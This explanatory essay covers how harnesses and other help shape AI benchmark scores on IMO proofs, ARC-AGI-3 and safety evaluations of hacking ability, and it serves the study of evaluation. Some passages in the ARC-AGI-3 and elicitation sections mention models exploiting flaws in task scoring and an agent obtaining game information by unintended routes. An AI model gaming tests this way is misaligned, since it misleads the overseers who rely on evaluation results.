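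In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either combinatorics problem.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes it as an agent whose actions are "tactics", short commands that each move a proof forward. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need 5 and 9 more tactics, the total reward from there is that of the longer part, −9, rather than the sum, −14. This encourages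 the agent to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more are needed, and a tree search uses both to decide what to try next.

The network first learned from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written. A version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, then translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof practised proving or disproving them. At the contest, the work on each problem went as follows:

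1. Experts translated the problem into Lean by hand.
2. If the problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidates. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. This removed 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.
3. Gemini wrote variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions. With further automatic changes, these came to hundreds of thousands per problem.
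4. AlphaProof practised on the variants and the original together, learning from every proof that Lean accepted, until it could prove the original.

AlphaProof learns nothing from failed attempts, so a hard problem presents the same difficulty as a hard-exploration game. Easier variants of the problem give it some successes to learn from, much as starting near the end of a recording did for Salimans and Chen's agent. On 258 past olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With practice on variants, using an average of 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 58%.

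AlphaGeometry 2 instead combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine starts from the facts given in a problem and applies fixed rules of geometry until it can deduce nothing new. If it has not yet deduced the statement to be proved, the language model suggests an extra point to add to the diagram, and the engine tries again. On the 2024 problem, the system added a point that created several pairs of similar triangles, and it solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translated version.

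### What the silver medal depended on

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) disclosed both the hand translation and the time taken, though not in its headline. Nover, in *Google’s own mathlete*, also reported a "silver medal performance" and noted that the students had only 4.5 hours per session. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its three problems, so within the contestants' time limit the two systems would have solved only the geometry problem, earning seven points and an honourable mention.

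The experts' translation may have mattered less. The judges, who included the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, had told Google DeepMind that they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the translated problems. In a side experiment, Google DeepMind's automatic translator correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof solved, so the experts' work probably helped AlphaProof little on those. One of the combinatorics problems was so awkward to put into Lean that the experts failed to do it on the first day.

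The geometry system relied more on work specific to one kind of problem. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that the language the first AlphaGeometry used to state problems could express only 66% of IMO geometry problems since 2000. It could not have expressed the 2024 problem, which concerns the sum of two angles. The team extended the language to cover 88%, or 44 of 50 problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of those 44. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) suggests that the rules of geometry account for much of the success of such systems. A program that added points at random solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, about as many as the first AlphaGeometry with its language model.

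Like Go-Explore's hand-crafted features, this geometry engine is task-specific, and it cannot help with an algebra problem. Lean is much more general. AlphaProof's search can save a proof state and return to it later, as Go-Explore did with emulator states, and it can do this for any theorem that can be stated in Lean. This also helps with new mathematics, but not with tasks where no program can check the answer.

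### Gold in natural language

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold in 2025. Both companies' models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. The models read the official problem statements and wrote ordinary mathematical prose within the 4.5-hour sessions, with no translation into Lean.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes the help the Gemini model had. Google DeepMind trained it further on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, gave it access to a selection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and added "general hints and tips" on IMO problems to its instructions. The model could also explore several solutions in parallel and combine them. IMO coordinators graded the answers but did not examine the system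 or how the company had used it. In its announcement, Google DeepMind did not publish the hints or say how much computing the attempt took.

Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not officially enter the 2025 IMO. Three former medallists graded its model's proofs and agreed on the scores. Most of what is known about the model comes from posts by OpenAI's staff, which Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Noam Brown wrote that it was not "an IMO-specific model" and used no tools, but that the company had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data. Jerry Tworek wrote that they had done "very little IMO-specific work", which implies that they did some.

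The mathematician Terence Tao responded to such announcements with a list of ways a team leader could make the contest easier. The leader could give the students several days, rewrite the questions, or allow proof assistants, and all three had counterparts in 2024. The leader could also let the students work together, steer them towards promising approaches, submit only the best of several solutions, or quietly withdraw if they did badly. Gemini's parallel attempts resemble the students working together, and its hints are a milder form of steering. OpenAI could have quietly withdrawn by saying nothing if its model had failed.

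| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Problem statements | Translated by experts | Official text | Official text |
| Time | 19 seconds to three days per problem | 4.5 hours per session | 4.5 hours per session |
| Disclosed help with mathematics | Lean, a geometry engine, practice on variants | Selected solutions, hints, extra training | Selected training data |
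| Graders | Two mathematicians with IMO experience | IMO coordinators | Three former medallists |

Past solutions and general advice are a weak form of task-specific help. Contestants prepare with both, and neither contains the answer to a new problem. But they make the score less informative about mathematics unlike that of an olympiad. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, objected that people were assuming OpenAI's model was much more general than AlphaProof without any direct evidence. For Gemini, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) soon provided some evidence. It reports that another advanced version of Deep Think reached gold level in programming two months after the olympiad, though programming contests also consist of short, well-defined puzzles.

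The publicly available models in July 2025 were further behind. The best of them scored slightly under 40%, or fewer than 17 points, on the same problems in *MathArena* (2025). They also had help, since the testers had each model write 32 solutions and pick the best through a knockout tournament that it judged itself.

### An easier set of problems

The seven extra points in 2025 do not show that the general models were better than AlphaProof at hard problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems on a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems the models solved in 2025 rate between 5 and 25, and problem 6 rates 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, but the 2025 contest had no problem between 25 and 50, so the general models had no comparable problem to attempt. Epoch AI concludes that the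 real advance was in reliability, because each model had a single submission and wrote five long proofs without a gap.

### Perfect scores in 2026

The July 2026 results make it much harder to argue that general models had just been lucky with the problems. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 scored a perfect 42 points. The language model is the lightest in its family and comes from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company known in English as RedNote. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia at about the same time. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score.

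According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. It is unclear how much olympiad material either company used in training.

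Tests outside the official process suggest that a special entry is no longer necessary. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the startup Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for each. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a blind-graded test of eight models inside the company's coding software. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold, for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5 cost roughly $17, about 140 times as much. The problems were public by then, so these results are meaningful only if the models could not look up solutions. By contrast, AlphaProof's main training alone took about 80,000 chip-days, and Hubert and colleagues thought training on this scale was probably beyond most academic groups.

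### Early sign or separate route?

The timing and some continuity within Google DeepMind support the view that AlphaProof was an early sign of what general models would soon do. Thang Luong led the work on AlphaGeometry 2 and then the technical side of the 2025 entry. Trinh, Chervonyi and several people from the AlphaProof team also worked on that entry. Google DeepMind trained the 2025 model on theorem-proving data but has not said whether any of it came from AlphaProof.

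Google DeepMind was already testing a natural-language system on the 2024 Olympiad problems, and wrote that the results "showed great promise" without giving a score. So work on the general approach was under way before anyone could have built on the specialised system's silver medal.

OpenAI's result is the best evidence that general models took a separate route. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that the company declined an invitation to a formal version of the contest because it was concentrating on natural language. Alexander Wei, who led the project, wrote that it had required going beyond training on clear-cut, verifiable rewards. AlphaProof trained on exactly such rewards, since it learned only from proofs that Lean had accepted. Wei also wrote that language models had progressed steadily from problems that take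 top students about 0.1 minutes to ones that take 1, 10 and finally 100 minutes. Someone following that trend could have expected olympiad gold without knowing about AlphaProof.

Specialised systems were still improving when general models caught up with them. In 2025, the company Harmonic solved the same five problems with a model that, like AlphaProof, writes formal proofs.

The general models seem to have owed little directly to AlphaProof, but its success was still informative. Both approaches combined language models with reinforcement learning and used a great deal of computing per problem. The 2024 result showed that this combination could produce olympiad proofs if people translated the problems and a program checked the steps. A better language model could plausibly learn to do both jobs itself, and in 2024 one was already translating some of the problems. Go-Explore's saved states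 and room numbers were a different sort of help, because a model playing an ordinary game cannot give itself a saved state. A specialised success may therefore be better evidence about general models when they can almost do without the special help. This is a guess from two cases, both chosen in hindsight.

Forecasters did not treat the silver medal as a strong sign that gold would follow. In February 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 below 8%, and his fellow researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The median date in a set of forecasts quoted by Mowshowitz moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. Even so, traders on prediction markets thought a gold in 2025 unlikely shortly before it happened. One commenter quoted in the same post thought it had been reasonable to expect gold from a system like AlphaProof,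 and warned against confusing that forecast with one about a general language model. Either kind of system would satisfy a forecasting question that specifies only "an AI".

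## ARC-AGI-3: when the harness changes the score

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one official test on ARC-AGI-3 and 99.9% in another on the same games. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games meant to measure how well an AI system learns something new. Between the two tests, the testers changed the harness, the software around a language model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. The olympiad had rules for human contestants that people could try to apply to AI, but the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 had to work out for themselves which parts of a harness count as help, and OpenAI disagreed with their first answer.

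### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, launched the benchmark in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes stand for or how to win. The game waits for each move, so a slow model doesn't need the special pause that Astra needed in Montezuma's Revenge.

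*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes FT09, one of the public games. Small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to discover this rule by trying things and watching what changes. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to rule out the everyday knowledge that helps people in Atari games, so it has no pictures of keys and no words or numbers. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. They also wanted random play to complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed exceptions for easy first levels. Random play completes the first level of LS20 once in 355 attempts.

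Anyone can play the 25 public games. The Foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models. Some leakage is possible because the companies' servers have to process the screens during a test. The last 55 games are fully private and reserved for a competition.

The design follows Chollet's 2019 proposal to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than how well it performs any particular task. By this standard, the human tester who practised Skiing for two hours was far ahead of Agent57, which needed 41 years of play to score slightly more. Measuring intelligence this way also requires held-out tasks, because otherwise the developers' skill can be mistaken for the system's.

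### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs to finish a level of a game it has never seen. The score for a level is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the Foundation ranked the people who finished the level by how few actions they used and took the one in the middle, for example the third of five. (The printed formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115%.) If the human baseline is 20 actions, the scores are:

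| Actions by the AI system | h / a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.33 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |

The organisers squared the ratio because they thought half credit was too generous for taking twice as many actions. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number so that later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. Suppose an agent playing a five-level game matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. A final rule stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others.

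This formula counts only moves, so a model can reason for an hour before each one, and work through calculations in its reasoning, without penalty.

The Foundation reported that humans can solve 100% of the games and that the best AI models scored below 1%. The 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level, while the AI figure is a score under the formula, on which an ordinary person would get less than 100%. OpenAI later used the Foundation's records of human play to estimate that the average tester scored 48%, equivalent to finishing every level with 44% more actions than the baseline. momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, guessed 40 to 80% and called the Foundation's contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers had chosen their measures to get a striking result. The criticism of the headline is fair, but the gap was real, since even 40%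 was 80 times the best AI score at launch, 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The testers also stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The organisers consider the effect negligible, since the level would be worth at most 4% by then. But if the stop ends the whole game, the model also loses the later levels. These carry most of the weight, and the model might have played them well after a slow start.

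### The Duke harness and the organisers' rule

Before the launch, a team at Duke University built a harness for the Foundation. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so a record of past screens soon exceeds what a model can read at once. The Duke harness let the model search this record by writing Python code. The team developed the harness on three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and the model solved all three with about as many actions as people take.

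The organisers then took harnesses developed on those three games and tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports extreme results in both directions. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In BP35, it scored 0% with or without it.

The organisers concluded that, since the model could get 97.1%, it is not held back by how it sees the grid or enters moves, which seems right. They also concluded that gains from a specially engineered harness do not carry over to games its builders have not seen. Their example, TR87, is poor evidence for this because it was not one of the three games the builders had worked on, so the 97.1% is itself a gain on an unseen game. The Duke test shows that the harness helped on some new games and did not help on others.

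The resulting rule was strict. On the official leaderboard, every model would receive the same short prompt, with no tools and no harness made for the benchmark. The organisers wanted to exclude two kinds of preparation:

- **For particular games.** To show how little a score on the public games can mean, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying recorded human games.
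- **For this type of game.** A developer could train a model on thousands of generated lookalikes or write general advice on ARC-AGI-3 into the harness. The score would then partly measure the developer's intelligence.

The organisers compared a model under this rule to a person who walks into the testing centre without having heard of ARC-AGI-3. They set up a separate community leaderboard for harnesses and warned against reading its scores as progress towards AGI. They also expected the best general ideas from these harnesses to become part of the models, as step-by-step reasoning did after starting as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3.

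It was not always clear whether a harness was specific to the benchmark. The company Symbolica quickly published one in which a model directs several others and receives only short summaries from them. According to lairv, in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, an online discussion, the harness's developers said it was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

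### OpenAI's objection

Official scores stayed close to zero for some months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July 2026, and ARC Prize announced a record of 30.2% on 24 July in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Five days later, OpenAI published an objection. Its staff had found it odd that Sol could finish a Pokémon game and solve open problems in mathematics but failed at small puzzles. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced much of the trouble to two features of the official harness:

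1. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn.
2. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. Sol therefore lost its early moves and what they had revealed.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

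These settings gave Sol no information about the games. It remembered only what it had seen or worked out for itself, and it would have the same memory in any other long task, so the settings are not task-specific help. The human testers had also kept their thoughts from one move to the next, so the official harness put the model at a disadvantage to the people it was compared with.

The score is less informative about how Sol ranked against its rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI used the public games, while the official score comes from the semi-private ones. It is also unclear how to convert one score into the other. In April the organisers described the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. With the official harness, Sol scored higher on the public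 games than on the semi-private ones, which fits the earlier description.

The organisers want a minimal common interface mainly so that they can compare models. If every company brings its own software, a difference in scores may come from the software instead of the model. A bare interface also makes weaknesses easier to see, because the model has to decide for itself what to write down, and the organisers believe that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But a common interface can still suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning may hurt them more than models that rely on it less.

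Chollet largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He considered general settings acceptable if they are available to all customers and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

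### Astra's two scores

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the organisers had two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra meant keeping its private reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

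| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort affects the score a good deal when the model has to rely on its notes, but hardly at all when it keeps its reasoning. With the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points more than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance variation may explain why "none" beat "low" in the Standard column. The differences between the two columns are far too large and consistent to be explained that way.

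The notes Astra wrote under the Standard harness were often very compressed. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms and the other numbers for lengths. Astra therefore scored 62.7% while having to summarise its understanding of each game in writing and then play from the summary. This is a real skill, but few users would want a model to work that way.

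With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that an AI system might solve the games but need much more exploration than a person. Instead, once a model had inferred how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people do.

A few things limit the comparison. The organisers paid people for finishing games, not for using fewer actions, although OpenAI points out that models do not know how they will be scored either. People also had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, while the scoring formula does not count a model's thinking. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the organisers paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

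ARC Prize decided to publish both scores from then on, with a label for each, but press reports did not always keep the labels. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW found that reports had widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that its own launch coverage had done the same. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

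Models can also get help from training, which a label for the harness doesn't cover. The organisers suspect that leading models had been trained on a lot of material resembling the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, in which the player infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to particular numbers, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours. By September, any company could have trained a model on generated games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3. Astra's score on the semi-private games makes it unlikely that it had memorised solutions, but training on similar games could have helped.

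### Which gains reach held-out games

A better test of help than its label is whether the gain appears on games that nobody had prepared for. The results so far differ by the kind of harness:

| Harness | Public games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Written for one game (replay of human moves) | 100% | No recording to replay |
| General memory (kept reasoning and compaction) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13.3% to 38.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% to 99.9% |
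| Code tools | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13.3% to 85.1% | 72.56% for the competition winner, with no score for the same model without tools |

The replay program works because the games are deterministic, like the old Atari emulator. Each recording fits only one game, as Go-Explore's hand-crafted features did.

General memory has the clearest evidence in its favour, since Astra gained 37 points on games that OpenAI's staff had not seen. But being able to remember may help on a new task even when memories from earlier tasks do not. *Continual-ARC (2026)* tested harnesses that save programs and notes from one task for use in later ones, on puzzles from the first ARC-AGI benchmark. One model, GLM, solved 98% of the practice tasks and wrote down what it had learned. Another model, Qwen, did not measurably improve on 100 held-out tasks when given these notes, even though the tasks used the same building blocks.

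Qwen solved 18 of the held-out tasks with an empty version of the harness, fewer than the 31 it solved in a simple loop without memory. After training that taught it to use the harness, among other things, it solved between 47 and 52. This supports OpenAI's point, because a model's score also depends on whether it has learned to work with the software around it.

Code tools produce the largest gains on the public games. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents (2026)*, Sol's 85.1% came from a harness with a memory and the ability to write programs. The model usually writes a small simulation of the game, and *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes the procedure:

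1. The agent plays a few moves and writes a Python program that predicts what each action does.
2. It runs the program on everything it has seen so far and corrects any wrong predictions.
3. It simplifies the program, because a simpler rule is more likely to hold on the next level.
4. It tries out plans in the simulation before making a move in the real game.

With this harness, GPT-5.5 averaged 58% on the public games and completely solved 15 of the 25. The prompts and code contained nothing about any particular game. Because the agent had broad access to the computer, the researchers also had to check that it was not getting information by other routes. They found that earlier versions of their harness had been vulnerable to this.

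Part of the advantage comes from being able to check a program automatically. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an earlier agent that kept its rules in ordinary prose, so it could not run them against the record of past moves. *Schema* (2026) found that without the check, a revised rule in one game predicted the current level better, but its agreement with the agent's whole history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Without the planning step, an agent with a correct simulation took 233 actions on a level that otherwise took 65. Because the scoring formula squares the ratio, the extra actions alone can reduce a level's score by a factor of nearly 13.

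These results are all on public games, and two scores from companies that sell agent software presumably are too. NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% for Claude Opus 5, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reported 99.95%, compared with the official 30.2%. One competitor warned that results on the public games had been a poor guide to the competition leaderboard, so these systems may score lower on hidden games.

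The competition provides the missing evidence, though less clearly. Its games are fully private, and the winning programs can run offline. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first interim prize in the summer to Tufa Labs for an agent that writes and runs Python, much like the Duke harness, using an open model small enough to run locally. The team said that hand-crafted tools had made the model worse and that it did better when left to improvise. Tufa Labs later won the final competition with 72.56%, so a system built for ARC-AGI-3 can do well on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. We don't know how much of the score comes from the code tools, and the final entry may have differed from the summer one.

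*PRO-LONG* (2026) offers some evidence from outside the benchmark. Its harness saves a complete log of the game and lets the agent search it with code. With the log, the agent scored 18 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 than the same coding agent without one, and up to 2.2 times as high on NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game. Extra abstractions, such as note-taking tools, added little.

When ARC Prize ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, the model wrote new software for each game. For TU93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat and another for moving patrols. This code is as specific to one game as Go-Explore's room detectors were. But the model wrote it during play, which matters for new tasks because the model can do the same for a game that no person has studied. The organisers still treat such results as the combined performance of the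 model and its tools, since the people they tested had no computer to program.

### Late 2026 and the next benchmark

The Provider Adapter scores no longer separate the best models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports on results that the Foundation released on 4 December, including scores with the Standard harness. The table combines these with the official scores in ARC Prize's *Results*. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably comes from the Provider Adapter.

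| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The order of the top two models depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points when models must rely on their own notes, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by two when they can use their makers' memory features. The scores with memory features matter more for choosing a model for long tasks, because that setup is closer to how people use these products. The notes-only scores are now more informative about differences between the models, since no model has reached the ceiling there. Smaller models are far below it, and ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%.

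ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most work, the games are short and deterministic, and each has a definite way to win. According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

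## Safety tests: where special help is needed and where it misleads

The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 wanted to stop harnesses from making models look more capable than they are. People who test models for dangerous abilities also have to guard against underestimating them. If the test software cuts a model off halfway through a simulated cyberattack, the model fails the test, but someone who runs it with better software may succeed in a real attack.

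### "Can" and "cannot"

A model's high score supports a claim of general progress only if the help it had, meaning the harness, the prompts and any further training, would also be available on new tasks. Go-Explore's room detectors weaken such a claim because nobody has written them for the next game.

A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous has to hold for all the help that a determined user could supply. If H is the set of all such help, the number that has to stay low is

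max s(h), over every h in H

A test measures s(h) for one or a few kinds of help. Apart from chance, its result can't exceed the maximum, but it may be far below it. A high score therefore shows that the model can do the task, while a low score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right help. Task-specific help belongs in H too, because someone attacking one company's network can write software for that network and doesn't need it to work anywhere else.

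The help testers supply still has to be within reach of the people they are worried about, and it has to leave the difficult part to the model. A model that only runs a finished attack program has shown very little. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how much more a determined user can do with a model than with documents, search engines and ordinary software. If people complete 40% of a task with a search engine and 45% with the model, the model adds five percentage points, however well it does alone. Such experiments are scarce, and the existing ones, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have too few participants or lack a control group.

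### One model on both sides of a threshold

A model's measured hacking ability can depend heavily on the test software. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, gives models hacking exercises and estimates their 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon of the best recent models at roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

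Suppose a developer has promised extra security measures for any model with a horizon of 8 hours or more. The threshold is made up, but the horizons are AISI's estimates:

| Harness stops the model after | Estimated horizon | 8-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | About 2 hours | Not reached |
| 50 million tokens | About 14 hours | Passed |

The developer could truthfully report the first row and still release a model that passes the threshold for anyone who lets it run longer. Longer runs are not expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI made such long runs possible by using compaction, which also helped Sol on ARC-AGI-3. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

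A low token limit distorts results most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. The limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

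### Elicitation in practice

Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, separates it from measurement. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try the model on a small set of development tasks, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, for about 1,000 runs in total. This gives the model the help it needs without tuning that help to the test tasks.

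Afterwards METR looks for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring, which would make the result too high. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens, since too few would make the result too low. The result can still be imprecise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, and the upper end of the range matters more for that judgement than the middle.

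AISI now runs models with several token limits and checks whether the score is still rising at the highest one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the token limit affects scores on tasks other than hacking. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger limits, compaction and repeated attempts at each task. The table shows the average gain from raising the limit above the one other testers commonly use, or above the highest where their limits vary.

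| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
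| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the token limits were already high. But on HealthBench, the score hardly moved even though the limit rose more than 600-fold. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, such as by running a program.

Feedback also affected scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they did not. Whether such feedback is fair depends on the task. A hacker can see whether an attack has worked, so a test of hacking should give the model the same feedback. Someone who asks a model an expert question usually has no answer sheet, and much of the 25.2-point gain would therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

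More elaborate software doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products with METR's own general harnesses, resampling the results at random many times to allow for chance. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again, in 50.7% of the samples, effectively a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's other harness, Triframe, in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token limit barely changed its result. So testers have to try other harnesses before they can attribute a low score to a poor one.

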